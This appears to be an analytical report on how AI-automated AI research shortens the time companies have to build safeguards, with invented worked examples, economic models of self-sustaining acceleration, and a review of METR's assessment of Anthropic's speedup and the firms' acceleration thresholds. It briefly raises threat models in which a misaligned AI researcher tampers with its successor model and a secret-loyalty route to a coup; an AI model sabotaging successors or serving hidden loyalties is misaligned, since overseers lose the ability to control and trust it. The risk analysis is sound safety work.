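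The claim that automated AI research isn't a harm in itself therefore mostly holds. But companies should do more than use it to decide how often to test and how early to prepare, because the corruption of successors and the secret-loyalty route to a coup both require safeguards on the research itself.

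## How far faster AI research shortens the time to respond

Faster AI research may produce a dangerous ability before anyone has prepared for it, whether automated research is a threat or an indicator. How much this shortens the time to respond depends on whether the speedup keeps growing and whether work on safeguards speeds up with it.

### An invented example

Take again a company that expects a model with a dangerous ability in 12 months at the baseline rate and needs 9 months to build its safeguards. These numbers are invented. At a constant acceleration factor *a*, the time left is

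time left = 12 ÷ *a*

so at a doubled rate 6 months remain, three too few.

If faster research leads to still faster research, the rate will keep rising while the company works. Say it starts at double the baseline and doubles again every six months. The rate after *t* months is then 2 × 2^(*t*/6), and adding up the progress over *T* months gives

progress = (12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/6) − 1) baseline months.

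The ability arrives when this total reaches 12:

*T* = 6 × log₂(1 + ln 2) = 4.6 months.

That is only about six weeks sooner than at the constant doubled rate. The gap is much wider for more distant dangers. An ability 48 months away at the baseline rate would arrive in 24 months at a constant doubled rate, but in 11.5 months if that doubled rate itself doubled every six months. The current speed of research therefore matters most for dangers that are already close, while whether the speedup will grow matters more for those that look years away.

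AI tools could also help to build the safeguards. If that work goes half as fast again, it takes

9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 months

which is just in time at the constant doubled rate and about six weeks late at the rising one. The safeguards don't have to speed up as much as AI progress does, because the company had some slack to begin with. At any constant rate, it finishes in time if the work on safeguards speeds up by at least 9 ÷ 12, or three quarters, of the acceleration factor.

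Some of the work may not speed up at all. Suppose three of the nine months go on vetting staff and installing secure hardware, which AI tools do nothing to hurry. The same 50% speedup on the rest then gives

3 + 6 ÷ 1.5 = 7 months

and the company is a month late even at the constant doubled rate. If AI progress runs at more than four times the baseline, the ability arrives in under three months, and no amount of AI help with the other work would be enough.

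### Why a tenfold uplift is not a tenfold speedup

The acceleration factor in this example is easy to confuse with researcher uplift. If a company's researchers were getting ten times as much done, someone who confused the two might divide 12 months by ten and expect the dangerous ability in about five weeks.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked backward from that doubling to calculate how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

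Researchers improve the algorithms but don't add training compute, so if that keeps growing at its usual rate, the algorithms have to make up the whole difference:

algorithmic speedup needed = 1 + 1 ÷ (algorithms' normal share of progress).

This comes to 3 times if algorithms normally account for half of progress, and 2.5 times if they account for two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

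Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple relationship, known to economists as Cobb–Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

If AI adds only labour, the labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

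The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy discoveries faster, while its human staff grows at the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift might need to be about tenfold after several months. She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report. She compares a tenfold uplift to giving each researcher ten days to work in for every calendar day, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

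The answer changes a good deal if experiments depend more on computing power. With an exponent of one third for labour instead of one half, the same algorithmic speedups would take 2³ = 8 to 3³ = 27 times the labour. Put the other way round, a given uplift would achieve less. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, a tenfold uplift in the invented example leaves

labour exponent 1/2: algorithms 3.2 times as fast, overall progress 2.1 times, 5.8 months left

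labour exponent 1/3: algorithms 2.2 times as fast, overall progress 1.6 times, 7.6 months left.

Either way, the company has several months, not five weeks.

Cotra's calculation does not credit AI with any extra experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. He uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, so doubling software progress would take about 3.5 times the labour if compute stayed the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubled. After allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, down from METR's estimate of 80%.

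The dangerous ability arrives on the same date whichever explanation of the speedup is right. But a speedup that relies on ever more compute for experiments will weaken when the company can't get more chips, and a government could restrain it by limiting the supply of chips. Tadepalli thinks his result supports that kind of regulation.

Researcher uplift matters more directly for the safeguards. Some safeguard work, such as writing filters, needs few large experiments and could speed up by nearly the full uplift. In the invented example, a tenfold uplift would cut the six months of ordinary work to about 18 days. With the three fixed months, the safeguards would take 3.6 months, well under the 5.8 months available. This hopeful case requires AI to be as useful for safeguards as for making models more capable. Lermen expects it to be less useful, because safety is harder to score.

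### When the feedback sustains itself

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which it would compound. The economists mostly avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They ask instead when AI progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

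Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable models, which then help with the research. The economists measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

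direct effect + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on discovery) > 1.

The dividing line is 1 because growth is relative to what already exists. Once efficiency has doubled, researchers have to make discoveries at twice the old rate just to maintain the same percentage growth. With invented totals of 0.9 and 1.1, each doubling of efficiency changes the growth rate by

total 0.9: 2^0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.93, so growth slows by 7%

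total 1.1: 2^1.1 ÷ 2 = 1.07, so growth speeds up by 7%.

Economists have found that in industries from farming to semiconductors the direct effect is well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI has to make up the shortfall through the second effect. In this model, even a fully automated laboratory slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than its AI researchers improve. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

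Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers into a rearranged version of the condition:

return to research × effort gained per unit of AI ability × ability gained from efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the effect of efficiency is about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds around seven points. There is hardly any evidence on how much each extra point raises research effort, so they solve for the minimum it would have to be, which is 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15, or 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

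For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point

which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

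This conclusion could easily change. The 9% is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate their uplift and labour is only part of research effort. If effort rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's model, the fourfold uplift amounts to only about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold could also be lower. The tripling of efficiency covers only pretraining, the main phase of training, and the paper also cites an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

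In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine, call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

Acceleration can also start and then stop. Suppose that two necessary steps each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to

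0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55

so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. However much further AI improves that step, the gain can never exceed 2 times unless someone improves the other step too. Some gains also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half of its possible speed, researchers can double it once and no more. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of uneven progress to cause "growth spurts".

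A spurt costs much less time than a lasting speedup. If progress in the invented example doubles for three months and then returns to normal, the company covers six baseline months in the first three and has six left:

3 + (12 − 6) = 9 months

which is just long enough to finish the safeguards. The trouble is that three months in, the company can't be sure which situation it faces. It has six months left if the spurt ends then, and three if it doesn't.

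The biggest disagreement about bottlenecks is over experiment compute. If AI supplies almost unlimited research labour but the chips for experiments stay the same, progress may hit a ceiling. Economists use a parameter called ρ to describe how well one input can replace another. At ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. The more negative ρ is, the less extra labour helps. According to the forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed of software progress at about 2 to 100 times today's.

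The table applies some of the post's ceilings to the invented example. It assumes that software normally accounts for half of AI progress and that training compute keeps growing as usual. The last column gives the least time the company could have.

| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress | Maximum speed of overall progress | Minimum time left, out of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 8 months |
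| −0.5 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 4.8 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 16.5 times | 3 weeks |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No minimum |

A modest change in ρ can turn a manageable problem into an impossible one, and nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their model gave very different results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare what the teams achieve. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

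Forethought estimated the initial speedup from fully automated AI research using surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple Cobb–Douglas model. The estimate ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of software progress in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. On the table's assumptions, eightfold software progress would leave the company 2.7 months to respond. In Forethought's model, progress eventually slows as software approaches its limits, but the dangerous ability would probably have arrived by then.

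Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers can do with a fixed number of chips. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in one with 100,000 times the computing power. Researchers who could no longer make their runs bigger would miss gains like this. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for self-sustaining feedback, but he thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and larger runs can account for only a little of the improvement in that time. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. With fixed computing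 power, they might have looked for other kinds.

Baseline progress could also slow down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links AI progress to growth in computing power. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing power, models that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend predicts. Local opposition could slow the growth of computing power further. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled after pushback in the first three months of 2026. If baseline progress fell to half its old rate and AI then doubled it, the company in the example would have its full 12 months again.

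### METR's forecasting pilot

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on how likely a large acceleration was and what it would lead to. The participants were eight people METR calls experts, who have experience in AI research or forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting.

They estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a threefold acceleration of AI progress overall, so it is more demanding than Davidson's threefold threshold, which covers only software. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, six normal years come to

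9^6 = about 530,000 times

and all of it would have to happen in two years.

The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical computing power probably wouldn't.

METR then asked how various test results would change these estimates. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the two groups nearly agreed. The estimates changed little if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, partly because many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

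The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, using measures such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the superforecasters' much smaller estimates rose little in absolute terms.

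The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The superforecasters were split on this, and also expected technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. In effect, they thought the world could lose much of its safety buffer and still avoid a catastrophe.

The study is too small to be conclusive. The experts weren't representative of the field, some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions varied by orders of magnitude. The forecasts also predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so the participants might well give higher chances of a speedup today. The more useful finding is that a test of long research projects could reduce disagreement about how fast AI will progress without reducing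 disagreement about how much harm to expect.

### When people and organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will, which is a reason to expect less disruption than the pace of research suggests. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

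Slow adoption can make a large difference to the buffer. Suppose that a harm requires the ability that is 12 baseline months away and then another 24 months for organisations to start using it. Doubling the pace of AI progress changes the total from

12 + 24 = 36 months

to

6 + 24 = 30 months

so a doubling that would otherwise halve the time left takes away only a sixth of it.

This would delay harms that depend on many organisations changing what they do. Employers have to reorganise their work before AI can replace most of their staff. A president who wanted to use robot soldiers in a coup would need an army that had already bought them. A country with better AI models would also need time to turn its lead into factories and weapons, although fear of a rival could make its government hurry.

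Other harms need only one adopter, so slow adoption elsewhere provides little or no extra time. A criminal can use a new model to attack a hospital without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't have to wait either, though laboratory work would still slow that person down. A misaligned AI researcher could tamper with its successor before the company had released either model. A foreign government might attack a data centre because of what it expected AI to do later.

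It can even make things worse, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. A hospital that takes a year to update its software delays its own protection, and an attacker doesn't face the same delay. In the invented example, the 12 months would shrink while the 9 months stayed the same.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they don't treat slow institutions as a reason to relax. They want to find out whether drug testing, for instance, could become faster. They also criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down. If AI progress runs at twice the baseline pace, cutting the work on safeguards from nine months to six closes the gap as well as slowing progress to 1.33 times the baseline. At ten times the baseline, though, the safeguards would have to be ready in five weeks, and it is hard to see an institution reforming itself enough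 for that.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that such an extreme pace is near. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. If people still have to supply the judgement, their time limits how fast AI can accelerate its own development. But the agents wouldn't need to write good papers to speed up a company's research, since much of that work is coding and optimisation that a computer can check.

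The same divide means that some dangers could get closer much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics is more likely than a general one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the doubling at Anthropic also concerns well-defined tasks. Hacking is more like these tasks than laboratory work on weapons is. If the pace of progress doubled in hacking but rose by only a quarter in biology, a hacking danger that had been 12 months away would be 6 months away, and a biological one would be 9.6 months away. Safeguards that took nine months to develop would then be ready in time for the biological danger but three months late for the hacking one.

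## Whether the measurements give warning early enough

The company in the invented example knows from the first day how fast progress is, but a real company has to find out, which leaves it less time to prepare. If progress stays at twice its earlier rate and AI tools cut the work on safeguards to six months, the company in the example finishes just in time. If it took three months to notice that the pace had doubled, it would finish three months late.

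How early a measurement can give warning depends on which step of automation it measures. A model becomes able to do a research task, researchers start using it, they run more experiments, and some months later the company has a better model than it would otherwise have had. Task tests measure the first step, surveys and productivity trials measure the middle steps, and capability indexes measure the last.

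### Task tests

Task tests are leading indicators, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that a high score may not mean much for a real laboratory. Most benchmarks cover software engineering, not the choice of which ideas to pursue, and a company benefits little from a model until it has integrated it into its own work.

The tests also run out. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and its original graph showed the length of task that the best models could complete doubling every four months. That is an eightfold increase in a year, so a set of tests whose longest tasks are eight times beyond today's models lasts about a year. Replacing them is slow. If METR wants to time a two-month task on a person, it needs two months, in which the models' reach grows by

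2^(2/4) = 1.4 times.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding, and they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also had the models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful. So evaluators can't yet hand test design to AI, even though AI is helping to build the models they have to test.

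A test can also give its warning too early to be of much use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the task lengths people infer from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 amounts to

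log₂ 33 × 4 = 20 months.

A company that took the inferred figure as a description of its own research would be 20 months too early if its real work later followed the same curve. Naam doubts that it would, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. His benchmark lengths are estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the ratios are uncertain. Still, a company can't work out when to start spending money from a warning that comes a year or two early by an unknown margin.

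### Surveys, code counts and productivity trials

Surveys record how much help researchers think they are getting. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported in April drew considerable doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the figure means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, both in meetings and at the keyboard. The writer thought an uplift that large very unlikely.

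It was reasonable to doubt the survey, since people are bad at answering this sort of question. But if Cotra is right that the uplift had reached about tenfold by the autumn, the survey's fourfold figure for the spring looks more plausible, and anyone who dismissed it may have missed half a year's warning.

The twelvefold uplift that staff reported by October came from informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Interviews can be more informative. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that people used to be put off some experiments because each idea took a day or two of coding, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

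Counting what people produce avoids the problem of self-assessment, but it doesn't show how much more productive they have become. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the lines of code each engineer produces per day have risen eightfold, which it calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The same count could result from coding becoming enormously faster while the engineers wait on other things, or somewhat faster while they write a lot of code that isn't worth much.

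A productivity trial should do better than a survey. People do similar tasks with or without AI tools, as assigned at random, and the organisers compare the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend such trials, although they take significantly more effort than surveys. They have also become harder to run. By early 2026, a growing number of developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Nobody could reliably measure how long a single task took when developers ran several AI agents at once. The people AI helps most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trials understate the speedup, and the error may well grow as the tools improve.

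Although these measurements are flawed, they come earlier than any change in the models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum thread, dprkay (2026) guesses that better pretraining algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in a finished model than improvements made after pretraining. Researchers also need time to learn to use a new tool well. A real rise in uplift this month may therefore signal faster progress some time next year.

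### How long a trend takes to show

A capability index records the outcome directly, but only once the company has built the models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. On the METR graph that dprkay replotted, it has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which METR estimates is 1.9 times the earlier rate. The earlier rate was therefore about 15 points a year, and doubling it adds

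15 ÷ 12 = 1.25 points a month.

Suppose that the score of any one model could be three points too high or too low (an invented figure). The extra progress would take

3 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 months

to exceed this error, and the company would have to have a new model ready to test at that point. Even then, it wouldn't know what it was looking at. A model that scores five points above trend because it is unusually large looks just like four months of doubled progress. Only the models that come after it can show whether the trend has become steeper.

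Outsiders find out even later, because anyone who follows only public releases misses the period when employees are already using an unreleased model to help build its successor. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by dating them from the day when most employees could use them.

### Anthropic's evidence from February to August

Anthropic gave up its fixed safety buffer in 2024 because it couldn't predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. In February 2026, it rated the risk from automated research as very low, although it struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence behind this rating: the company's research tests, its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used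 the model.

In its original review, published in May, METR found this evidence inadequate. It objected that the survey had too few participants and too coarse a choice of answers, and it also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake favoured the conclusion that risk was low, and in such a small survey a single answer can noticeably change the results. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial speedup well before full automation.

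METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is good evidence about a model that people have been using for months, but a company deciding whether to release a model would not have it yet. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

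Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks.

Anthropic privately estimated a speedup of just under twofold and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, which partly excuses the "not yet" in the public version of its report. But METR worked through the private report's figures and found that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which no measurement in this field is accurate enough to distinguish from 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of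 acceleration that was occurring".

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this verdict. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. It interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It neither asked to try the unreleased models nor tried them.

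METR published its assessment on 5 November, along with its review of the August Risk Report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

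METR's main analysis of AECI gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and the other assumptions it tried gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark data alone aren't enough to rule out a fairly small speedup.

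METR's estimate was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the doubling. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to distrust the lower figure. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison. This could matter for the company's own threshold, because its policy compares current progress with the fastest rate the company has sustained without significant AI help, rather than with an average that includes a slow period.

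METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on their own, although staff saw "signs of life".

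Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. METR could list what it had seen, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe it. These are roughly the leading indicators, while the benchmark trend that METR could publish is a lagging one. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

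Readers therefore have to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during or before the project, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. If that risk has influenced METR, it has presumably made its public criticism milder.

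### Less acceleration in the public data

The data from released models alone can be read as showing only one jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise the same pace as before. Mowshowitz calls this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the unreleased models refute it. Adding the latest of them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

The jump could simply reflect extra training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an early analysis, suggested that Anthropic might have used more for Mythos Preview than the company's trend implied. If so, later models would fall back towards the old pace. METR's confidence that compute wasn't growing faster counts against this explanation, though dprkay wonders whether METR meant to rule out a single large increase or only a steeper trend.

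dprkay tried fitting a jump and a steeper slope together. With the change of slope at Mythos Preview, progress afterwards runs at 1.63 times the old rate. Allowing ten weeks for the model to affect research makes it 1.69. dprkay's own view is that METR is right about a doubling now, but that the pace for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times, and that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. The table collects the estimates.

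| Basis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| AECI before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
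| dprkay, after a one-off jump | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, after a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 times |

A more basic doubt is whether AI coding agents caused the recent speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the public index already showed a doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to work through a problem before answering. That earlier doubling came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. Nobody credited AI coding agents for the first break, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If both companies sped up once, by about the same amount, the simplest explanation may be that Anthropic got the same benefit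 from reasoning training a year later.

On this account, dangerous abilities are still arriving sooner than the old trend implied, but the speedup is a single step that has already happened, not the start of a feedback loop, and it is weak evidence of how much of the research AI is doing. The chief evidence against this account is METR's judgement that AI was the main cause by October, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, but he also thinks AI has added much more research labour than he expected.

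A shift from one leading company to another can also look like an acceleration when none of them has changed pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this in the companies' revenue, another quantity that people watch for signs of a takeoff. Total revenue at the leading companies he tracked grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was on course for 8 times in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten. Suppose the slower company grows 3.5 times a year and begins with 80% of the revenue:

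first year: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8 times

second year: 0.58 × 3.5 + 0.42 × 10 = 6.2 times.

The total speeds up only because the faster company has become a bigger part of it.

### The filings and the November determination

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to tell investors about risks to its business. It first filed in late October. In the first week of November, its filing contained the statement that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

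On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, partly because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The acceleration test concerns how fast a company is moving over several models, so the company can meet it even if no single model does. This makes a new model's documentation an odd place to look for the answer, but most outsiders would look there, and anyone who read only the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 would have got the wrong impression.

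How late was this? In the view of METR, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. The formal determination came 118 days after that date, or nearly four months. At double the baseline pace, the company in the invented example would have used up

4 × 2 = 8 baseline months

and would have

(12 − 8) ÷ 2 = 2 months

left to complete nine months of work. Anthropic wasn't idle or ignorant for those four months, since its private August estimate was already close to two. A company can prepare before it declares anything. But a government or a rival that was waiting for the declaration couldn't.

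The determination would have come even later if Anthropic had counted only the progress it had already observed. Its policy also counts progress it expects. An acceleration test can warn in advance only by doing this, so the warning's reliability depends on the accuracy of the company's forecasts.

Outside forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of anyone at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. He had given a 50% chance that AI would make human researchers unnecessary by the end of 2028. Five days after METR's report, project members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed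 down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone, five months ahead of their own scenario.

So the forecasts changed because the measurements had changed, and they gave little additional warning. Anthropic should be able to forecast better, since it knows what it is training next and how its experiments are going. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details, so the public won't be able to check them when the next models arrive.

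### OpenAI's fivefold test

OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level, a fivefold speedup that lasts several months, is more open to the criticism that it comes too late. If "several" means three and each generation of models takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, about three generations would pass before the company could say the indicator had been met.

The pace would have to climb to five times the baseline first. Take the rising rate from the invented example, which starts at double and doubles again every six months. It reaches fivefold after 7.9 months, and the sign is complete three months later. The progress made by then is

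on reaching fivefold: 17.3 × (2.5 − 1) = 26 baseline months

three months later: 17.3 × (3.54 − 1) = 44 baseline months.

By the time a company relying on this sign alone noticed the doubling, it would have gone through more than three and a half years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace since it happened. A danger 12 months away at that pace would have arrived more than six months earlier.

OpenAI doesn't rely on this sign alone. An AI agent that outperforms human research scientists would also put a model at the Critical level, and the High level is supposed to come well before either sign. A lagging sign can still be useful, because if the tests fail to show how good a model is, the speed of the company's progress will eventually show it.

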